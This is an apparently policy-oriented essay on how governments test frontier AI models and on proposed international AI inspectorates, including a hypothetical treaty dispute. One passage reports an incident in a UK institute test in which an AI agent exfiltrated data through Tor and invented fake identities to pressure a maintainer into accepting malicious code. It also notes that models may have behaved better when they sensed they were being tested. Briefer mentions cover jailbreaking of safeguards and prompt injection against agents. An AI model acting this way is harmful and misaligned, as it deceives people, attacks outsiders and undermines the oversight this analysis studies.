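The EU's AI Act gives its evaluators far more power on paper. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission's AI Office checks this in stages:

1. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
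2. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though the wording is probably broad enough to cover them.
3. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
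4. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that means up to 600 million.

The Commission's enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, so nobody has much experience of how a reluctant company would respond.

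Article 78 contains the matching duty of confidentiality, which binds both officials and outside experts and covers trade secrets, source code and matters of national security. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The chemical inspectorate, by contrast, lets a state's secrecy label last indefinitely. Deletion leaves less to steal, but it would cause problems in a dispute like the one over Douma, where people were still arguing about the evidence years later. The AI Office could reduce these problems by keeping a cryptographic commitment to each file it deletes and checking the company's copy against that commitment if the case reopened.

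Most leading Western developers have also signed the safety chapter of a code of practice issued in July 2025, though Meta refused to sign. The code sets out one way of complying. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the company supplies an interim report. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely on the totals. If someone steals the weights, the company must report the theft within five days. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive details.

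The code lets a company black out parts of a report if the national security laws that apply to it require this. So the US government could in principle classify a finding about an American model and keep it from the EU without the developer breaking its promise. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. And because the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, most of them may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

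### China's compulsory registration

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90 per cent of the service's answers must be acceptable. Regulators then try the service themselves. They can also make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Everyone involved must keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential.

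Much of this testing concerns political and other prohibited content, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules also don't cover models that a company never offers to the Chinese public. China's closest counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies launched in 2025. It has no publicly known right to see a company's unreleased models.

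### One unreleased model, two governments

In October 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The model is long out of date, but their joint report is still one of the fullest public accounts of two governments examining the same commercial secret.

Each institute ran its own tests of the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards, and compared the results with those of models already on sale. In the American hacking tests, the new model solved 32.5 per cent of the tasks and the best older model solved 35 per cent. In the British tests, the new model solved 36 per cent of the tasks at what the institute called apprentice level, and the best older model solved 29 per cent. The two friendly evaluators therefore reached different answers on whether the new model was better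 at hacking, because they had set different tasks. If they had been rivals, each could have cited a credible figure against the other.

Both the American and British evaluators got past the safeguards, the Americans in most cases with publicly known methods and the British routinely with a mix of public methods and ones they had developed.

The two governments shared access to the model and a set of findings, which Anthropic received before the release. Because the tests were separate, neither institute had to give the other its questions. The report omits Britain's private methods, and nothing in it suggests that either government received the model's weights.

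Exercises with more governments have used much less sensitive material. In 2025 Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of personal data. They took their tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model was safest. The exercise belonged to an international network of government institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the network's members, which do not include China.

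### When Washington told Britain to wait

Events in September 2026 showed the limits of relying on goodwill. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. OpenAI submitted its Astra model to the institute at about the same time. Later that month the White House asked both companies not to give Britain new models until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with three models launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

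An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible. The British government replied that its institute still collaborated closely with industry, including Anthropic. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

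The American reasoning is coherent, since whoever first has a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, and its institute lost access because of a request that no court reviewed or treaty restrained. British officials also learned nothing about the models from the refusal, because the reason for it was unrelated to what a test might have found.

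"Voluntary" may not describe the American arrangement very well either. In June 2026 the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it later restored access. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the ban chaotic. In July the government began deciding which organisations could have early access to the newest models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Still, a company would hesitate to refuse a voluntary test to a government that can cut off its foreign customers.

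### Who decides what the public reads

The British institute published a report in December 2025 that pooled its results from more than 30 models without naming them. The pooled results show how fast AI is improving but not which model to worry about. Readers who want to know about a particular model often depend on the developer's release report, which may include a short summary of the institute's findings.

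The American centre used to publish more. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He argued that open findings help all researchers, and that the centre had usefully exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to an Associated Press investigation in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On 24 November it did invite comments on a draft about how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The centre is still willing to discuss its methods in public, which is useful to other evaluators, but readers can't learn how a given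 model did.

Nearly all the evidence outsiders can read for AI companies' safety claims comes from the companies' own evaluations or from evaluators they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims rest entirely on these sources, which is too strong because governments also test models. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find a serious fault in three. If companies can block the bad reports, the public will see seven clean ones and no sign that any are missing.

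Companies can fairly reply that describing a way around a safeguard before they have fixed it helps attackers. This justifies delaying publication, but not letting companies veto it. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish. An evaluator could do the same, leaving out any details that would still be dangerous. At the least, it could list every model it has tested, so that readers could see which reports were missing.

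### Whose side are the evaluators on?

Most people who can test frontier models learned how at a company that builds them. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before that. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In April 2026 the Trump administration planned to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the centre, then changed its mind (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Jake Taylor, who established the centre according to his author's note, now runs an AI company. His *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) argues for public, standardised tests, which would at least make it matter less who runs them.

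No published case shows that an evaluator's move to an AI developer changed a finding or resulted in a competitor learning a secret. The risk is still real, because an evaluator who has studied five companies' safeguards is valuable to any one of them. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison, and senior British officials may need permission for outside jobs for two years after they leave. The EU requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of AI developers. Banning evaluators from moving to a developer for a year would protect most details of safeguards, because these go out of date quickly, but it would deter some of the few people able to do the work.

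Governments can also put pressure on evaluators. According to the Associated Press, the American centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre would benefit from both, since it has no permanent director and a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

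### A test that reached real people

Evaluators also have to keep the model itself under control. On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of a hacking exercise and found ten in which an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In one run, it invented people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer did not accept it, and the institute has found no evidence of real harm.

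The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and it accepted that its own choices were partly to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests. The incident is alarming for an evaluator that holds secrets, because a model that can send data out of a test system could also send out confidential test questions or another company's files. Older inspectorates' rules on locked rooms and staff clearance are designed only to prevent theft by people.

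The aftermath was more encouraging, because Anthropic and the institute, which need each other, disagreed in public without either accusing the other of a breach of confidence. They published separate reports on the same day in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved worst but, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains, disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have noticed that they were being tested.

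### Could rivals work this way?

Rivals can already test each other's published models. In September 2025 the American centre examined several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing Chinese permission, because anyone can download their weights. It reported that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. But the centre's tests of unreleased American models stayed mostly private, so Beijing must have seen it more as a competitor than as a neutral evaluator.

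Joint work on test methods could probably include China, because the 2025 exercise didn't require anyone to reveal secrets. Agreeing in advance on which hacking tasks count would help prevent evaluators from producing different rankings.

Sharing unreleased models would be harder. The US-UK tests depended on an alliance, and even then the US government asked companies to withhold models from Britain. It is very unlikely to let Chinese officials test an American model with its safeguards off, and the Chinese government is very unlikely to allow the reverse. The EU's method wouldn't work either, because it relies on companies wanting to sell in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese regulator couldn't pressure them by threatening to block sales there.

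That leaves each government to test its own companies' models and tell the other what it found. Nuclear safeguards also start from states' own accounts, but inspectors then check those accounts by measuring the material. Without a similar check, few people in Beijing would believe an American assurance that an American model was safe, particularly if the evaluator reported to the White House and published nothing. None of these evaluators is equipped to search a rival's territory for undeclared training runs, either.

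## Which designs for an AI oversight body have been proposed, and how would they handle a disputed case?

A government can test its own companies' models but not a rival's, and researchers have proposed several institutions to fill that gap. Harack and colleagues divide them into two kinds. In direct verification, a rival state or an international body examines the data centres and records itself. In indirect verification, it examines the national regulator that inspected them. The verifier usually prefers direct verification because it provides more reliable information, while the state being checked usually prefers indirect verification because its most closely guarded secrets can stay with its own officials. Harack and colleagues don't choose between the two or say whether states need an international institution.

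Most proposals resemble one of four designs: a standing agency with its own inspectors, rival states that inspect each other, national regulators with an international auditor, or a neutral technical facility with a small staff.

### A standing agency

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help its members benefit from AI, so that membership would offer more than inspections. He would build it in stages. Government institutes would first test new models and agree on common methods, then the agency would monitor compliance remotely, and eventually its auditors would visit data centres. Only the early stages, which the institutes carry out, have begun. A companion treaty would allow only states with certified regulation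 to import the most advanced chips.

A 2026 proposal from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, relies less on visits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate whose main tool is a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records and patterns of cloud use. An anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They propose this because governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron.

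Critics usually say that such agencies can establish facts but can't act on them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that Russia shielded Syria from stronger penalties at the UN Security Council after the chemical weapons inspectorate had found against it. Belfield answers three other objections. To the objection that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, he replies that testing models will produce evidence about the danger. To the objection that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, he replies that training needs huge and visible equipment. To the objection that the nuclear agency has failed, he replies that most assessments of it are favourable. This last reply is now weaker, because he wrote it in 2024, before the agency's inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

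### Rivals who inspect each other

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue that the United States and China could verify limits on AI with existing technology. Under their proposal, which they call whole-lab inspection, each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine the hardware, and read code, work logs, internal messages and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI agents would help them search the material.

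The 1987 missile treaty is a partial precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But an inspector who reads a laboratory's work logs learns how to train the model, whereas watching trucks reveals little about how to build a missile.

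Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets by hacking companies or bribing employees. That is probably true of many secrets, but an inspector could legally read nearly all of the files every day, whereas a thief gets only some of them and risks being caught. The reply also covers only trade secrets, and an army that shares a company's chips would have other concerns. The design's main attraction is that two frightened governments could set it up in months.

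*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines mutual inspection with an agency, and would require more than most proposals. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of more capable AI until it can proceed safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ cap used in the examples so far. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. An international technical body could also demand copies of the model, including the finished weights.

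### National regulators with an auditor

Belfield contrasts his agency with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. This organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as international bodies for aviation and shipping do. Its auditors would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and was enforcing them. Harack and colleagues describe a variant called peer certification, in which members send experts to assess each other. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works this way.

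If national regulators oversaw AI companies, a company's secrets would go no further than its own government, but other governments would have to trust a regulator they don't control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that national rules already require developers to report on their own systems, but says this doesn't replace external oversight. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of one treaty proposal, warns that national regulators may lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even their own country's law.

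The same critique is more hopeful about China than this suggests. It considers full independence unrealistic there but thinks a regulator could be competent and open to oversight, as China's civil nuclear authorities are when working with international inspectors. This precedent is limited, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection. The auditors might also struggle to identify which office to audit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese institutions with a stake in AI safety, including the army, and says Beijing still has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority.

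### A neutral building

The jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could be a separate institution. A neutral state or an international organisation would run it, preferably in a country close to neither side. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The equipment could encrypt every output with two keys, one from each side, so neither could read a stolen copy alone. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the computers if someone attacked the building.

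The facility would need engineers and guards but few investigators, because it would handle only questions that the two sides had already turned into programs. Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors for disputes that no program could settle. The assessors would read the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time. Harack and colleagues also suggest that states could keep some of their ordinary AI chips in such facilities. A state that left the agreement would lose those chips, which would give it a reason to stay.

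Nobody knows how to make such a facility secure. Harack and colleagues say that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. The facility also couldn't search for undeclared data centres.

### What past treaties can and can't tell designers

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements: the nuclear agency, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the American-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They described the purpose and powers of each, who governs it, and what happened when members suspected a violation.

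Wasil and colleagues' cases are most useful as warnings, because one example is enough to show that a problem can occur. The Wassenaar members decide everything by consensus and cannot expel anyone, so Russia has been able to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. The nuclear agency reserves 13 of its 35 Board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that leading AI powers might similarly get permanent seats or extra influence. Five very different agreements can't establish their other conclusion, that strong inspection powers have been crucial to treaties' effectiveness. One of the powers they cite is the chemical inspectorate's challenge inspection, which no member has ever requested.

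Two teams drew on a larger sample, the Alva Myrdal Centre's record of 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international institution did the inspecting under 18 of 38 mechanisms, and states inspected each other under the other 20. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong historical support for an AI inspectorate, but the record also supports mutual inspection.

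In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that institutions handle only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for checking a challenged claim. They infer that an institution's credibility matters most when states are in conflict. Even so, they would start with oversight between one government and one AI laboratory, and build towards an international inspectorate later. The two teams could give different advice because the database records what negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether the inspections caught anyone or whether another design would have worked better.

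A small team at an AI safety hackathon analysed 128 agreements from the same centre's database to see how well the inspected party could answer back. They coded each agreement for the power to inspect, the burden of complying, and the ability to challenge a finding. Inspection power and compliance burden rose almost together, while the ability to challenge lagged behind. Agreements with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection. The lag is a good reason to check any AI treaty for a right of reply. It's weaker evidence that past treaties treated the inspected party unfairly, because two powers that inspect each other can protest or retaliate without a written appeal procedure, and the coding would miss that.

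Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She judged each by its technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, its political support and how soon it could start. A public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments did best, since researchers could build one without permission. Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre did poorly, because only a central body with legal powers could demand them. These are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest which tools could be in place before a treaty.

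### An accusation against state B

None of these studies shows how a design would handle a real dispute, so a hypothetical one is useful here. States A and B belong to a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A company in B has declared a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using 50,000 chips for 52 days. But A's satellites recorded heat from the data centre for 93 days, long enough for 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at the same rate. A has also intercepted a message in which an engineer talks about continuing the run. B says that its armed forces used the chips for the other 41 days, and that the data centre's records would reveal both the military work and the company's training methods.

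**Who receives the evidence.** A could give a standing agency the satellite pictures and show the intercepted message to only two or three of its officials. If the agency used the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, A might not have to reveal the message, because the agency's own power data would show 93 days of heavy use when only 52 had been declared. Triggers would also produce false alarms. If the agency watched 500 sites and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any month, inspectors would face about 60 a year, and each might require a visit to a site that holds confidential information.

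If A had inspectors inside the company, it wouldn't need to give its evidence to anyone. The inspectors could ask for the records of those 41 days, though B might guess from the request that A had been listening. If national regulators handled the case, A would have to complain to part of the government it was accusing. It would probably hand over the pictures but not mention the message. The neutral facility wouldn't need tips, but A could use the message privately to decide which records to request.

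The designs differ in who would get access. B's own regulator would have the easiest access, since its staff could hold military clearances and read everything, but A would be least likely to believe them. Under managed access, B would have to convince the agency's inspectors that the shielded military job hadn't continued the company's training run. Rival inspectors could read the company's logs, but the dispute is about the military's logs, which B's military would almost certainly insist on keeping separate.

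The facility could do better here if B had filed cryptographic commitments while the chips were running. A program could then check whether any job in the 41 days had started from the company's declared model, and report only yes or no. Without those commitments, B would have had months to prepare false records. B would also have to bring military files into a building that A's guards help protect.

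Under the *International Agreement*, the outcome would depend on whether B was the United States or China. Those two countries are at first the only members of the executive council, which approves challenge inspections and can act only by consensus. Either could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory, while any other country would have no vote.

An agency's staff would report their findings, and its governing board would decide whether 41 partly explained days amounted to a violation. B should at least be able to see the satellite pictures and answer them in writing. B couldn't fairly be expected to answer a message it hadn't seen, so the agency would have to either persuade A to disclose the message or leave it out of its reasoning, which could let a guilty company go.

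Under mutual inspection, country A would make the accusation, inspect country B's companies and judge the result. B could protect itself by using its own inspectors in A's companies and making accusations in return. That might restrain two equal powers, but it wouldn't help a country with one AI company against a country with ten.

If B's regulator cleared the company, A could complain to the international auditor, which would review the regulator's work, not the 41 days. The auditor's main sanction would be to withdraw B's certificate. If chip imports depended on that certificate, as they would under Belfield's companion treaty, one company's disputed run could cut off the whole country's chip supply. The auditor might well hesitate to impose such a large penalty on such evidence.

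The facility would make the narrowest finding. B could contest a "yes" by asking for the check to be repeated on different machines, but if the answer stayed the same, B could dispute little except the program. This design depends on turning broad aims for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check, a problem Shih and colleagues examine. If the question were badly worded, a company could pass the check even though it had used the 41 days to train a slightly altered copy of its model.

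Three months later, a newspaper publishes two pages that describe the company's mix of training data and name the military unit that used its chips.

If an agency were handling the case, the suspects would include its staff and every government that had received the report. Giving each reader a slightly different copy would help identify the source. B would probably demand that the inspection stop during the leak investigation. The agency should refuse, because otherwise a guilty company could halt an inspection by leaking its own papers. Different people should therefore handle the inspection and the leak investigation.

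The leak would endanger mutual inspection most. B would blame A's inspectors and could expel them the same day, A would expel B's in return, and no neutral official would be there to find out who leaked the pages. With national regulators, the leak would most likely have come from inside B, where ordinary courts could try the culprit without having to lift anyone's immunity. The neutral facility shouldn't hold any readable documents, but if the pages did come from there, every model it had ever checked might be at risk.

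If the newspaper printed the intercepted message, B could identify the engineer and change its codes. Only the agency is likely to have needed a copy of the message, whereas in the other designs A could have kept it to itself. The agency therefore offers A the best chance of a credible finding, but it also puts A's source at the greatest risk.

### Staff, money, votes and membership

The proposals leave many of these choices open, so parts of this table are inferences from how each design would work.

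| | Standing agency | Mutual inspection | Audited regulators | Neutral facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Perhaps hundreds of international officials | Each rival's own officials | National officials and a few auditors | Engineers and guards |
| Who pays | All members | Each rival for its own inspectors | Mostly national governments | The states that use it |
| Who can stop a check | The board, unless triggers are automatic | The host, at the cost of its own access | The host government | Either side |
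| What a state without frontier AI gets | A vote and some reports | Whatever the rivals choose to share | A part in auditing others | Possibly the role of host |

An agency's hardest problem would be finding staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars for nuclear and chemical inspectors and 500,000 to 3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. Hiring a hundred inspectors at a million dollars each would cost 100 million a year. That is a lot for an international organisation, but about 6 per cent of the price of the 50,000 chips in B's data centre, at roughly 31,000 dollars a chip. Members could afford it, though they might object to paying inspectors more than ambassadors. Wasil and colleagues suggest that good engineers would be more willing to join a body that also did inspiring work of its own.

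Under the *International Agreement*, the council's members fund the regular budget and decide how to share the cost. This would spare poorer countries the expense, but while the council has only two members, either could cripple the body by withholding its share. Either could also veto any decision of the technical body. The drafters accept this because no treaty would work without both members, and they prefer a council small enough to act quickly.

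Most countries would have little influence over such a body. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres that offer the chips used for AI. The rest would have almost nothing for the body to inspect, but an AI disaster could still affect them.

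Countries would have some reasons to join a body run by others. Belfield's proposal and the *International Agreement* would both deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. This is a strong incentive, but it may also cause resentment. India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons. A vote on the board would be worth more to these countries if they could form their own view of the facts, and a public database like the one Krawec describes would help them do so cheaply.

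Taiwan is a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The *International Agreement* suggests copying the approach used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan hasn't joined the nuclear treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the nuclear agency. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for the chip industry, which matters far more to it than Taiwan's nuclear plants do.

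### Does AI change too fast for this?

The chemical weapons inspectorate still uses most of the procedures it adopted in 1997, because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its procedures continually.

A fixed cap would also weaken quickly. The *International Agreement* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After three years it would be a twenty-seventh of the original, so a developer could match a model that had once needed 50,000 chips for 58 days by using about 1,850 of the same chips for the same time. Wasil argues that an agreement need only last until scientists learn how to build advanced AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. At this rate, a cap alone wouldn't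 stay effective for even 10 years, because the number of operations needed would by then have fallen by a factor of about 59,000.

Under the *International Agreement*, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so a single veto would restore the old limits. It would be safer to have the limits tighten by a set amount each year unless the members voted to stop it. However, inspectors would then have to visit more and smaller sites every year, and would collect more people's secrets.

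The drafters also propose banning research that makes training more efficient, which could slow the erosion of the cap. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But inspectors would be investigating what people think about and discuss, which is much harder to verify and much more intrusive than counting chips. The drafters call this a complex and sensitive undertaking.

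### Is it too easily copied?

Gomes argues that controls on large training runs miss much of the danger. Many developers publish their models' weights, and people can run the smaller models on ordinary computers. These models often fall below the thresholds at which the strictest rules apply. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, and researchers have done it with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. Smugglers also get chips past controls. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips.

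The objection holds for models that are already public. No inspectorate can account for every copy of a file, and none of the four designs attempts it. The objection is much less persuasive for the next frontier model, because someone still has to train it. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary. Gomes doesn't reject arms-control models either. He wants safeguards built into the chips, overseen by an international body with a role like the nuclear agency's.

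Copying would still limit what a finding against B could achieve. If the company published its model's weights on the day the inspectors arrived, the inspectors could establish whether it had broken the cap, and other members could punish B and watch its next run more closely. But thousands of people might have downloaded the model before the inspectors finished their report.
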